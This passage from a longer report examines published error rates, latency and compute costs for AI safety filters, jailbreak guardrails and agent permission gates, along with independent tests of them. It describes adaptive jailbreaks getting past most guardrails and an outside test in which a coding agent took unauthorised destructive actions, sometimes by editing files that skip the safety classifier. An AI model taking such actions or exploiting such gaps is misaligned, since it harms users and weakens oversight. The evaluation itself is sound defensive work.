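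A filter most affects specialists whose work overlaps with the harms it guards against, such as chemists, virologists and security researchers. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and a small classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. They give no figures for the difference, but it shows that two mechanisms with the same refusal rate on everyday chat can differ in how often they flag scientists' harmless requests.

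A low overall rate can hide a very high rate for a small group. Suppose that 50,000 of the 10 million exchanges are harmless questions from biologists, and the filter flags 5% of them, or 2,500. Suppose it also flags 0.025% of everything else, or about 2,500 more. The overall rate is then 0.05%, but the filter wrongly refuses biologists 200 times as often as everyone else. A developer who tested only hard biology questions would wrongly conclude that the filter was unusable for the public. A report should therefore give separate rates, each with its own count, for ordinary traffic, for lookalikes and for affected specialists.

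The Constitutional Classifiers can stop an answer at any point, so a long answer is more likely to trigger a false alarm than a short one. The probe's smoothing window reduces this risk, because a single odd word is not enough to trigger a refusal. But a test on short questions and answers could still understate how often the system would interrupt a long report or program.

### The GuardrailAgent benign set

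*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with a growing collection of known jailbreaks and attack methods, then checks the model's answer. The paper reports 16 false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts, a rate of 1.6%, which gives an upper bound of 2.4%. On the same prompts, the rate was 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.6% for Meta's PromptGuard and 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

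ChatGPT-5 wrote the 1,000 harmless prompts. Of these, 900 are plain requests, such as one for an email asking a professor for more time on homework. The other 100 are role-play prompts, which the researchers included because both harmless users and attackers often ask chatbots to play a part. None of the prompts came from real users, and the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 only for legal and harmless prompts, so the set probably contains few specialist questions or harmless prompts deliberately written to resemble harmful ones.

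Chang and colleagues show two of the 16 mistakes, both on role-play prompts. One prompt asks the chatbot to act as a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns, and the other asks it to act as a guide and plan a day in Rome. The paper does not break down the mistakes by type. If all 16 were on role-play prompts, the false-positive rate would be 16% for role-play and zero for everything else.

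The researchers also refer to a "revised benign dataset" without explaining what they changed, when or why, or giving the rate on the earlier version. A revision can be proper, since some prompts that ChatGPT-5 wrote might have turned out not to be harmless. But if the researchers removed prompts after seeing that their own system had flagged them, the false positive rate of 1.6% would be too low. Publishing the original set, the number of prompts removed and the reason for each removal would show whether this happened.

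Chang and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes mainly reflect cautious matching and do not reveal a safety risk. Human reviewers and a GPT-5.1 grader examined the flagged prompts and current models' answers to them and found nothing unsafe, which confirms that these were false positives. The false positives are still a nuisance to users, who would have received a harmless answer if the defence had let the prompt through.

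The argument is more useful as an explanation of what causes the false positives. The prompt about Rome matched an entry in a public jailbreak collection, but that entry is an ordinary request for a travel itinerary. GuardrailAgent gathers such collections automatically and nobody checks the entries by hand, so harmless prompts end up on its list of attacks. Removing them might correct many of the mistakes with little effort.

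The same design could also make the problem worse over time. When the output check flags the answer to a prompt that the input check allowed, that prompt becomes a candidate for the list of known attacks. If the output check was wrong, the system could then wrongly flag similar prompts. The researchers show that detection improves as the list grows, but they do not report how the false-positive rate changes.

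### Comparing detection at the same false-positive rate

A ROC curve shows the trade-off between a filter's detection rate and its false-positive rate by plotting one against the other at every threshold. Developers usually publish only one point on the curve, and rival developers may choose very different points.

Chang and colleagues ran GuardrailAgent and Llama Guard 4 at their default settings on jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model. GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of the jailbreaks and Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%, but GuardrailAgent also wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, 16 times the rate of Llama Guard 4. At these rates, in 10 million exchanges that included 100 jailbreaks, GuardrailAgent would catch about 94 jailbreaks and wrongly flag about 160,000 harmless exchanges, while Llama Guard 4 would catch 72 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The comparison does not show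 how many jailbreaks Llama Guard 4 would catch if it were made strict enough to flag 1.6% of harmless prompts too.

It is fairer to compare filters after setting them all to the same false-positive rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did with WildChat. To set a rate of 0.1%, a tester might run a filter on 10,000 harmless conversations and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, so that the filter flags ten. Because ten is a small count, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%. The invented developer's 200 harmless requests are far too few to set a rate of 0.05%, because flagging just one of them is already a rate of 0.5%.

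Two systems with the same false positive rate on one kind of traffic can have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues set both their version of the older two-classifier system and its first replacement to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real customers' queries, the older system refused 0.073% and the replacement 0.038%. They measured these rates in different weeks, which may explain some of the gap, but a detection rate reported "at 0.1% false positives" is still incomplete without the name of the harmless dataset.

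Wu and colleagues tested 18 models, and these choices varied widely among them. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's LlamaGuard-2 wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. LlamaGuard-4, WildGuard and OpenAI's open safeguard model, among others, did the reverse. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard-8B was the most balanced, both when judging the reasoning that some models write out before answering and when judging their final answers.

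| Model and text checked | Unsafe content missed | Safe content flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reasoning | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final answers | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Checking more stages of an exchange adds false positives. If YuFeng-XGuard-8B checked both the reasoning and the final answer and stopped the exchange whenever it flagged either, it would wrongly stop at least 16% of safe exchanges, and as many as 31% if its mistakes on the two never overlapped.

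These rates are far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues set on WildChat, even though Wu and colleagues also took safe prompts from WildChat. But Constitutional Classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the guardrail models covered nine categories of risk, including hate speech and reckless financial advice. OpenAI's model flagged a harmless question about investment products as unqualified financial advice. Most of the labels also came from a majority vote of three language models, and a wrong label can make a correct verdict count as a false positive.

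Wu and colleagues rank the models by F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. This score depends on how much of the test set is unsafe. A filter that blocked every prompt in this test would have an F1-score of about 70%, higher than at least five of the 18 models achieved on prompts. The same filter would be useless in a product, and if only 1 in 100,000 prompts were unsafe, its F1-score would be close to zero.

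The best setting depends on how the harm from misses compares with the harm from false positives. Yang recommends adding DeepSeek-V3 to the rules where an agent could do irreversible damage, and using the rules alone where interruptions would mostly annoy programmers. The model's false alarms often involved routine but less common commands, such as copying files to a test server, because it lacked information about the project's policies. In a pilot, Yang ran the model only when the rules had already produced a warning or a request for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the extra false positives, a better trade-off than either of the two main settings. Yang has not yet published the full results.

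### Refusal figures for Constitutional Classifiers

The refusal figures that Anthropic has published for Constitutional Classifiers seem to show a steady improvement, but they measure different things.

| System | Published figure | What it measures | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | "Too many harmless queries", no rate | Wrong refusals | Not stated |
| Updated version, reported in 2025 | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals compared with Claude alone | 5,000 conversations |
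| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Share of queries refused | First week of real traffic |
| Final system | 0.05% | Share of queries flagged for refusal | Real traffic, December 2025 |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but used too much compute and refused too many harmless requests. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a later version, which Anthropic tested against automatically generated attacks. The prototype's robustness and the later version's low refusal rate therefore can't be combined into one result. Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on harmless queries written by a contractor to reduce wrong refusals.

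An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but that does not make it negligible. By the usual standard, the 95% confidence interval for a non-significant increase includes zero. Anthropic's intervals are symmetric around the estimate, so this one must also reach at least 0.76 points. An increase of that size would mean 76,000 more refusals in 10 million conversations.

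Cunningham and colleagues later describe the 0.38 as the older system's refusal rate on real traffic, and call the new system's rate of 0.05% "substantially lower". This comparison, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, compares an increase in refusals with the total share of requests flagged. Flagging a request that Claude would have refused anyway raises that share but doesn't add to the increase in refusals.

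The two rates also use different units, since 0.38% is a share of conversations and 0.05% is a share of queries. If a typical conversation contained five queries and each refused conversation included one refused query, a refusal rate of 0.38% per conversation would equal 0.076% per query. Five is an assumption, but the example shows that the difference in units alone could account for much of the apparent improvement.

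The 0.073% is a better baseline because Cunningham and colleagues report it, like the 0.05%, as a share of queries on real traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third, which is still a gain if it holds, since the final system also costs much less to run. However, the final system refuses more queries than either of the two intermediate systems, which refused only 0.038% and 0.036%.

The period covered by the 0.05% figure is slightly unclear. The main text says it comes from a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, but an appendix describes all four systems' rates as first-week figures. In a shadow deployment, the system scores real traffic without acting on its decisions. Users never saw refusals, so they had no reason to rephrase a flagged question and trigger the filter again, as they might in normal use.

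A flag rate also differs from a false-positive rate because it includes correct flags. In the earlier example, only 95 of about 5,100 flags are correct, so the two rates are almost identical. But if 1 in 2,500 queries were an attack, 10 million queries would include 4,000 attacks. A filter that caught 95% of them and flagged 0.05% of all queries would produce 3,800 correct flags and 1,200 false ones. Its false-positive rate would be about 0.012%, and 76% of its flags would be correct.

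Readers can therefore infer from the 0.05% figure that the false-positive rate is unlikely to be much higher, which is valuable, but not how many of the flags were mistakes. Anthropic could find out by having people label a random sample of flagged queries. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the precision to within about five percentage points.

### Refusals, halted tasks and reviewers' time

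The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does after it flags something. If a chatbot refuses, the user has to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who asks 20 questions a day would get three or four wrong refusals a year. A biologist who asks as many questions but faces the 5% rate in the earlier example would get about one a day, and might reasonably give up on the product for work.

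Agents take many actions for each task, so even a low false-positive rate per action can interrupt a large share of tasks. Yang's rules flagged 2.1% of harmless actions. If mistakes are independent, an agent that takes 50 harmless actions has a 66% chance of at least one false positive, and adding DeepSeek-V3 would raise this to 91%. Some of these false positives would be warnings that let the action run. Anthropic's permission gate had a false-positive rate of 0.4% in the company's own traffic, which gives an 18% chance of at least one over 50 checked actions. Halting an action matters most when nobody is watching, because the agent may wait for hours or leave a job half finished.

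Yang warns that blocking safe actions erodes trust in the gate. That can become a safety problem if users respond by switching the gate off or approving everything. Claude Code's users were already approving 93% of permission requests, and frequent false alarms encourage the same habit.

Some companies send flags to human reviewers instead of refusing. Users lose less this way, but the company has to pay for the reviewers' time, and strangers may read private conversations that contained nothing harmful. If each review takes three minutes, the roughly 5,100 flags at a false-positive rate of 0.05% require about 255 hours. At a rate of 1%, the 100,000 flags require about 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. That reviewer would find a harmful exchange about once every 50 hours, and could easily miss it after a thousand false alarms.

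## Checking latency and computing cost

Users wait for a safety check even when it flags nothing, and the company has to run it on every request. The developer of the invented filter says it adds 12 milliseconds of latency. That figure doesn't include how much computation the filter uses, and it may describe only the fast cases.

### Delay, computation and money

Reports often mix up the extra time users wait, the extra work for processors and memory, and the extra money the company spends. A mechanism can add little to one of these and a lot to another. SelfDefend, one of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested, runs a second copy of a language model to check each request while the main model works on it. Running both at once kept the added delay negligible, but the second copy still uses computing power and memory.

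Financial cost matters most when a mechanism calls another company's model, because the company usually charges by the token. Yang reduced this cost with a cache that sends the model only the new part of a growing conversation. In simulated sessions of 50 turns, the median number of tokens sent fell from about 750,000 to 96,000. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the checks for one session would cost about 10 cents instead of 75. Yang estimated the token counts from text length and called no model in this test, so it provides no evidence about delay.

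### Delay to the first word and to the whole answer

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it, so a check can delay the first word, the end of the answer or both. Suppose a chatbot shows its first word after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 10, and a check takes 50 milliseconds.

| When the check runs | First word appears | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 10 s |
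| On the question, before the model starts | 0.55 s | 10.05 s |
| On the question, while the model starts work | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| On the finished answer, before the user sees any of it | 10.05 s | 10.05 s |

A developer could truthfully say that the last arrangement adds 50 milliseconds, although users would stare at a blank screen for ten seconds.

Checking the answer in small batches as the model writes it avoids most of this wait. The system can hold back each batch until the check is done, which slightly delays the first word. It can also show the text immediately and stop when the check flags something, which adds no delay but may let users see some harmful text.

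The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ also runs as the model writes, with very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a similar probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. They give no measured delay alongside this estimate.

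The measured delay also depends on the test requests. Wang and colleagues found that some checks on the question had a negative delay during attacks, because blocking an attack saves the time the model would have spent answering it. False positives can also lower the average response time. One version of SelfDefend wrongly blocked 22.1% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, which would have made it look faster if those quick refusals were included in the average. Delay is best measured on harmless requests that receive a full answer.

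### Averages and slow cases

In a hypothetical two-stage system, a first check takes 1 millisecond, and 5.5% of requests go on to a second check that takes another 400 milliseconds. The median delay is 1 millisecond because more than half of requests skip the second check. The mean is 1 + 0.055 × 400, or 23 milliseconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, is 401 milliseconds.

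All three figures are correct, but the 95th percentile can change sharply when the share of requests sent on changes slightly. If the system sent on 4.5% of requests instead of 5.5%, the 95th percentile would drop from 401 milliseconds to 1, while the mean would fall only to 19. The mean is the best guide to the total wait over many checks. An agent that takes 50 checked actions would wait about 1.2 seconds on average, whereas multiplying the median by 50 gives only 0.05 seconds.

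Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, report this pattern for a real two-stage detector. Its median delay is 53 milliseconds and its 90th percentile is 60, but its 95th percentile is 571. The jump shows that between 5% and 10% of requests took the slow route. The mean is 104 milliseconds, about twice the median. They did not model cold starts, when a server has to load the detector first, or sudden bursts of traffic, so the slowest requests in real use could take even longer.

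Adding up the times of a filter's parts can also underestimate its latency. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter whose parts take 38 milliseconds in total, but the whole system had a median latency of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a 99th percentile of 326.

Some uses have a strict time limit. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a 95th percentile latency of 118 milliseconds for checks on messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, against a limit of 150. The paper rightly reports this separately from the roughly four seconds that the large central models take to answer. But up to 5% of the checks could have exceeded the limit, so readers also need to know what share did.

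### How many requests a percentile needs

Since 1% of requests are slower than the true 99th percentile, a test needs 299 independent requests for a 95% chance of including even one of them, by the same calculation as for a 1% error rate. Estimating the percentile well takes more requests, because one or two slow cases are too few. Requests sent in one burst share the same queue, so they provide less information than the same number of independent requests.

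Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, reports a 95th percentile latency of 0.745 milliseconds for a permission gate, from a test suite of 14 cases. That figure is the slowest of the 14 times. With 14 independent calls, there is a 49% chance that none is slower than the true 95th percentile, so the figure could be too low. It could instead be too high, because the slowest call was the first on the list and may have included start-up time.

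Larger samples are easy to collect when a check is fast. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed each of its checks 10,000 times in a loop, then timed the same loop with no check. One check, which looks for sensitive text, took 0.24 milliseconds on average and 0.35 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while the empty loop averaged 0.01 milliseconds. With 10,000 independent timings, the estimated 99th percentile will usually fall between the true 98.8th and 99.2nd percentiles. But the test used a single thread and a stand-in for the language model, so the results don't show how the checks would perform on a busy server.

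*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) ran 100 warm-up operations before taking 1,000 measurements in each of five processes. It warns that its figures are times for whole operations, not the delay that its security controls add.

### Hardware, load and input length

On a busy server, requests wait in a queue. If requests arrive at random and a filter handles them one at a time, the average wait before the check starts is:

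wait = *s* × *u* / [2(1 − *u*)]

Here *s* is the time per check and *u* is the share of time the filter is busy. At 75 requests a second, a filter that takes 12 milliseconds per request is busy 90% of the time. The average wait is 54 milliseconds, which raises the total delay from 12 to 66 milliseconds. Servers often process requests in batches, which lets them handle more traffic but can make individual requests wait.

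Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, measured how load affects the latency of a system that Uber uses to check requests to its agents and their replies. On one accelerator chip, 99th-percentile latency rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second to 104 at 50. The test limited inputs to 4,096 tokens and excluded network time, so users' waits would be longer.

Two 2026 papers timed filters made by other developers. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found that public classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The paper's own probe took 26 milliseconds on its own and 4 milliseconds when it reused the computation of a model that was already processing the text.

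*Opir* (2026) compared a new family of filters with existing ones on texts of 1,024 tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard had a median latency of 98 milliseconds, compared with 26 for the largest Opir model. The paper claims that all four Opir models are at least ten times as fast as Nemotron at the median, but by these figures the largest is less than four times as fast. Nemotron processed more texts per second, however, 62 against 51, probably because it handled several at once. Which of the two is better therefore depends on whether a company wants to shorten users' waiting time or process the most text on the same machine.

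These papers provide timings of existing filters by people who didn't build them, but each paper also promotes a competing filter. They cover only models that anyone can download, which excludes Constitutional Classifiers.

### The overhead of Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic reported that the first Constitutional Classifiers used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. In the successor paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the older design's overhead at 100 and express the other designs' overheads relative to it. The last column of the table roughly converts these figures to percentage increases over the unguarded model, assuming that the older design still added 23.7%.

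| System | Relative overhead | Approximate addition to the unguarded model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Older design with two classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 36% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The 3.5% is therefore a percentage of the older system's overhead, not of the compute needed to run Claude. Converting between the two is uncertain because the systems protected different Claude models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

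The paper's most prominent cost figure, a 40-fold reduction, uses the most expensive of the four systems as its baseline. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of the savings came from newer models and better software. Costs fell 5.4-fold between the second and third systems, including a threefold reduction from updating the larger classifier alone.

The researchers report that moving from the third system to the final one cut compute roughly eightfold, and a reader can check that figure. In the third system, a classifier about a third of the larger one's size read all traffic, and the larger one read about 10%. This took about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The final system's probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives about 8.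 The saving depends on the traffic, however, and if a wave of attacks raised the share passed on from 5.5% to 20%, the final system's overhead would nearly quadruple.

The paper's main text gives no delay in milliseconds and does not state the hardware, load, batch size or input lengths behind its figures for computing power. A reader can conclude that the final system needs far less computing power than its predecessors, but cannot tell how long users wait when an exchange goes to the larger classifier.

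### AgentTrust's median delays

Yang gives median delays for AgentTrust, the rule-based permission gate, and its rivals on both test sets.

| Gate | 300 scenarios | 630 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden text patterns | 0.05 ms | 0.03 ms |
| AgentTrust's rules | 1.72 ms | 2.04 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt | 1,345 ms | 1,271 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, as Yang configured it | 3,558 ms | 4,315 ms |
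| AgentTrust's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 1,461 ms | 8.6 ms |

The combined gate's median latency was 170 times lower on the larger set because of the mix of test cases. When the rules block an action, that decision is final and the gate doesn't call DeepSeek-V3. In the larger set, 55% of actions were dangerous and the rules blocked about half of all actions, so the median fell among the fast cases. In the smaller set, only 43% were dangerous, and the median action went to DeepSeek-V3. Dangerous actions are rare in normal use, so nearly every action would take the slower route, which averages about 1.6 seconds per action, or about 80 seconds over 50 actions.

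Yang ran the rules one action at a time on an Apple M4 chip. DeepSeek-V3 ran on its provider's servers, whose hardware is unknown, and Yang estimates that the network trip alone takes 200 to 600 milliseconds. Even without that trip, DeepSeek-V3 would almost certainly be slower than the rules, but the comparison is partly between a local program and a remote service. Yang gives no high-percentile latencies, input lengths or results under load.

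### Measuring speed and detection together

Many changes that make a mechanism faster also make it less thorough. Suppose the developer of the invented two-stage system raises the first check's threshold so that only 1% of requests go on to the second. The mean delay falls from 23 milliseconds to 5, and the 95th percentile from 401 to 1. But if the first check now sends on only 80 of 100 harmful requests, down from 98, the system can catch at most 80. Reporting the old threshold's detection rate with the new threshold's delay would combine results that neither threshold achieves on its own.

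AgentTrust's speed has the same limit, since the fast rules miss far more dangerous actions than the slower combined gate. Turning off the component that looks for dangerous sequences of actions cut the rules' delay from 1.77 milliseconds to 0.22 on the smaller set without changing the error rates. But Yang tested each action separately, so the component had no sequences to detect, and the test could not measure what is lost by turning it off.

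A fast defence can be nearly as effective as a slow one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks on an unguarded Llama model succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, reduced this to 13.5% when it checked the question, but it was among the slowest defences. Llama Guard added almost no delay but only reduced the rate to 22.7%. One version of SelfDefend was nearly as fast as Llama Guard and reduced the rate to 15.0%.

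The developer of the invented filter should therefore publish these details with the 12 milliseconds:

- whether it is the delay to the first word or to the complete answer, and whether users see any text before the check finishes;
- the mean, median, 95th and 99th percentiles, with the number of requests timed and the share sent to any slower check;
- response times for the same harmless requests with the filter switched off;
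- the hardware, requests per second, batch size and input lengths, and whether network time is included;
- the added computation and memory compared with the unguarded model, and any fees for outside models;
- the threshold, length limit and time-out rule, with the miss and false-positive rates measured at those same settings.

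## What independent tests have found

Outside tests of safety mechanisms tend to find more errors than the developers' own tests. The results seldom contradict each other directly, because outsiders usually write new cases, and often harder ones. Readers therefore have to work out whether a worse result comes from a real weakness, the choice of cases or a poor set-up.

### Guardrail models on public and new prompts

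In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models that anyone can download, most from companies such as Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba. Each model classified 1,445 prompts once, 935 of them harmful and 510 harmless. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections and wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and only 33.8% of the new ones.

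Young measured both figures, so the study does not show that Alibaba overstated anything. Young tested Qwen3Guard with the same settings on both sets, and it did well on the public prompts, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to have caused the bad result on new ones. Trying seven versions of the model's instructions also changed its accuracy by only one percentage point.

The new set has only 145 prompts, but chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, which assumes the prompts are unrelated, but 75 of them were requests disguised as either research or business. If prompts in the same category had a correlation of 0.1, the set would be about as informative as 42 independent prompts, and the margin would be about 15 points. Even at the top of that margin, Qwen3Guard's accuracy on new prompts would be below 50%.

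A bigger problem is that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A model that approved every prompt would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it handled attacks the same way in both. The counts behind Young's percentages allow a fairer comparison, using harmful prompts alone. The last two columns of the table give ranges because the published percentages do not show how each model did on the ten harmless new prompts.

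| Model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The reported 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B nearly disappears after accounting for the far larger number of harmless prompts in the public set. The model approved almost everything, so it was scored correct on those prompts. The smaller drop for IBM's Granite-Guardian also nearly disappears. Young's conclusion that every model did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too broad. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about one in three harmful prompts in the new attacks, down from about nine in ten in the public set.

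Young suggests that the cause may be contamination (developers had trained their models on prompts from the public tests), but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. A typical public prompt is an outright request for malicious software, whereas in one of the new ones, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks about access to a database. Another of Young's examples, a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, would seem harmless to many people. If a label is debatable, a "miss" may only mean that the model disagreed with the people who labelled the prompt.

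Difficulty also varied among the public prompts. The ten models together missed 46% of the jailbreaks in a collection from 2022 and 2023, but at most about 24% of any category of plain requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Developers could have trained on either set. To separate contamination from difficulty, a tester would need new prompts of the same kind as the public ones. If accuracy fell on those too, the likely explanation would be that developers had overfitted their models to the public tests.

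An outside tester can also make a mechanism look worse than it is. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly refused 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. The other 38% or so presumably got answers that Young's program could not read as a verdict, which were counted as errors. A company using the model could treat an unreadable verdict as a refusal. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B also ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on how Young worded the instructions.

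Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B sometimes began answering a prompt instead of classifying it, a problem that an accuracy figure would not show. An automatic check found this in 11.1% of Granite-Guardian's responses and 13.6% of Nemotron's, though Young confirmed only a sample by hand. Users would see these answers only if the surrounding software displayed the guardrail's own text, which it normally would not.

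### Thirteen guardrails under the same attacks

Wang and colleagues compared 13 versions of nine guardrails, each protecting the same small Llama model against nine kinds of attack, using 100 to 1,000 prompts per attack. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so partly harmful answers did not count. GuardReasoner, the best guardrail, reduced average attack success from 23.7% to 13.5%, though this average combines very different results.

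The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and at least 91% of the time with 11 of the 13 guardrails. Some guardrails look much more effective when the averages exclude that attack.

| Guardrail | Average attack success, all nine attacks | Average for the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 15.2% |
| GuardReasoner, checking the question | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| WildGuard, checking the question | 14.3% | 4.1% |
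| Llama Guard, checking the question | 22.7% | 14.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 23.5% |

GuardReasoner did nothing against the adaptive attack, but across the other eight attacks it stopped about three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A developer who tested only on those eight could therefore truthfully report a strong defence, even though an outsider who tested only on the adaptive attack would find no effect.

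In one independent comparison, SmoothLLM, which scrambles some characters in a prompt before the model reads it, seems to be worse than no guardrail. Nearly all of the difference comes from its worst result, on a set of 600 prompts where attack success rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. An increase that large should be checked for technical faults before anyone relies on it. On the kind of attack that suits SmoothLLM best, success fell from 13 in 100 to two in 100, which is outside confirmation that the guardrail can work.

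The overall ranking depends on the researchers' choice to give equal weight to attack success, the share of attacks that got past the guardrail, delay, memory use and false positives. Meta's Prompt Guard came first. The version of GuardReasoner that checks the question came last, although it was the best at preventing successful attacks. One of the two versions of SelfDefend came third. Wang and several co-authors had developed SelfDefend, so the comparison is independent for most of the guardrails but not for that one.

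Neither Young nor Wang and colleagues tested Constitutional Classifiers. Young excluded commercial systems because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. The closest thing to an outside result for Constitutional Classifiers is still that the experts found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the permission gate in Claude Code, allows a closer comparison because Anthropic published its error rates and an outside team then tested the product itself. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also appears to have used this set to tune the quick first check and to decide how much of a conversation to give the gate. For new actions of the same kind, 17% is therefore more likely to be too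 low than too high. In a separate test, the gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one prompt, a user asks Claude to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket, on a system that also has similarly named jobs the user has no right to touch. Fixed rules determined which targets each prompt authorised.

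Claude Sonnet 4.6 then worked through the prompts on simulated systems with auto mode on. The researchers counted each attempt to change something as one trial, for a total of 253.

| Test | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 9 of 52 (17%) | about 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
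| The same test, only actions that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The same test, only file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used such different tasks. Part of the gap comes from file edits inside the project, which auto mode leaves unchecked because users can review them through version control. In the simulated systems, the lists of jobs, services and stored files were files in the project folder. When Claude could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list instead, and the classifier did not check the change.

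Whether those edits should count as misses depends on how the real system works. On an ordinary computing cluster, editing a local list would not cancel anyone's job. But many companies control their servers through configuration files, and an automatic process may act on a change before anyone reviews it. For those companies, the unchecked edits are a gap in the gate's coverage.

Leaving out the file edits reduces the miss rate only to 70.3%. Deleting stored files was the hardest of the four tasks and accounts for 29 of the remaining 64 misses. Without that task as well, the classifier still missed 35 of 56 unauthorised actions, or 62.5%. Most of the gap between the two tests must therefore have another cause.

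One likely cause is that the classifier does not receive the output of Claude's commands. If Claude lists the jobs on a cluster and cancels one that belongs to a colleague, the classifier receives the job's name but not the list that shows who owns it. Anthropic accepts this weakness because attackers plant hostile instructions in command output. Anthropic also examined the gate's misses and found that it usually detected the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. With the prompts from Ji and colleagues, consent was the difficult part of nearly every decision.

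The cases were hard, but they were within the gate's intended scope. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name, and an agent that answers a vague request to clean up old branches by deleting remote ones. Cancelling jobs and deleting branches were two of the four tasks in the outside test. The gate missed 17 of 32 unauthorised actions in the job task and 17 of 22 in the branch task.

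Thirteen of the 22 false positives came from restarting services, where the gate often blocked restarts that the user had authorised. Claude then retried the blocked commands one at a time, which added to the count. Ji and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 29.5% for this task, but they divide the 13 by all 44 actions. Dividing by the 40 authorised actions gives 32.5%.

An outside test needs the same scrutiny as a developer's. Claude Opus decided whether each action was authorised, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The researchers reversed the six disputed verdicts and found that the miss rate hardly changed. However, at a similar rate of disagreement, about 30 of the 253 verdicts would be disputed. If all 30 were authorised actions that Claude Opus had wrongly counted as misses, the overall miss rate would fall from 81% to 76%, which is still very high.

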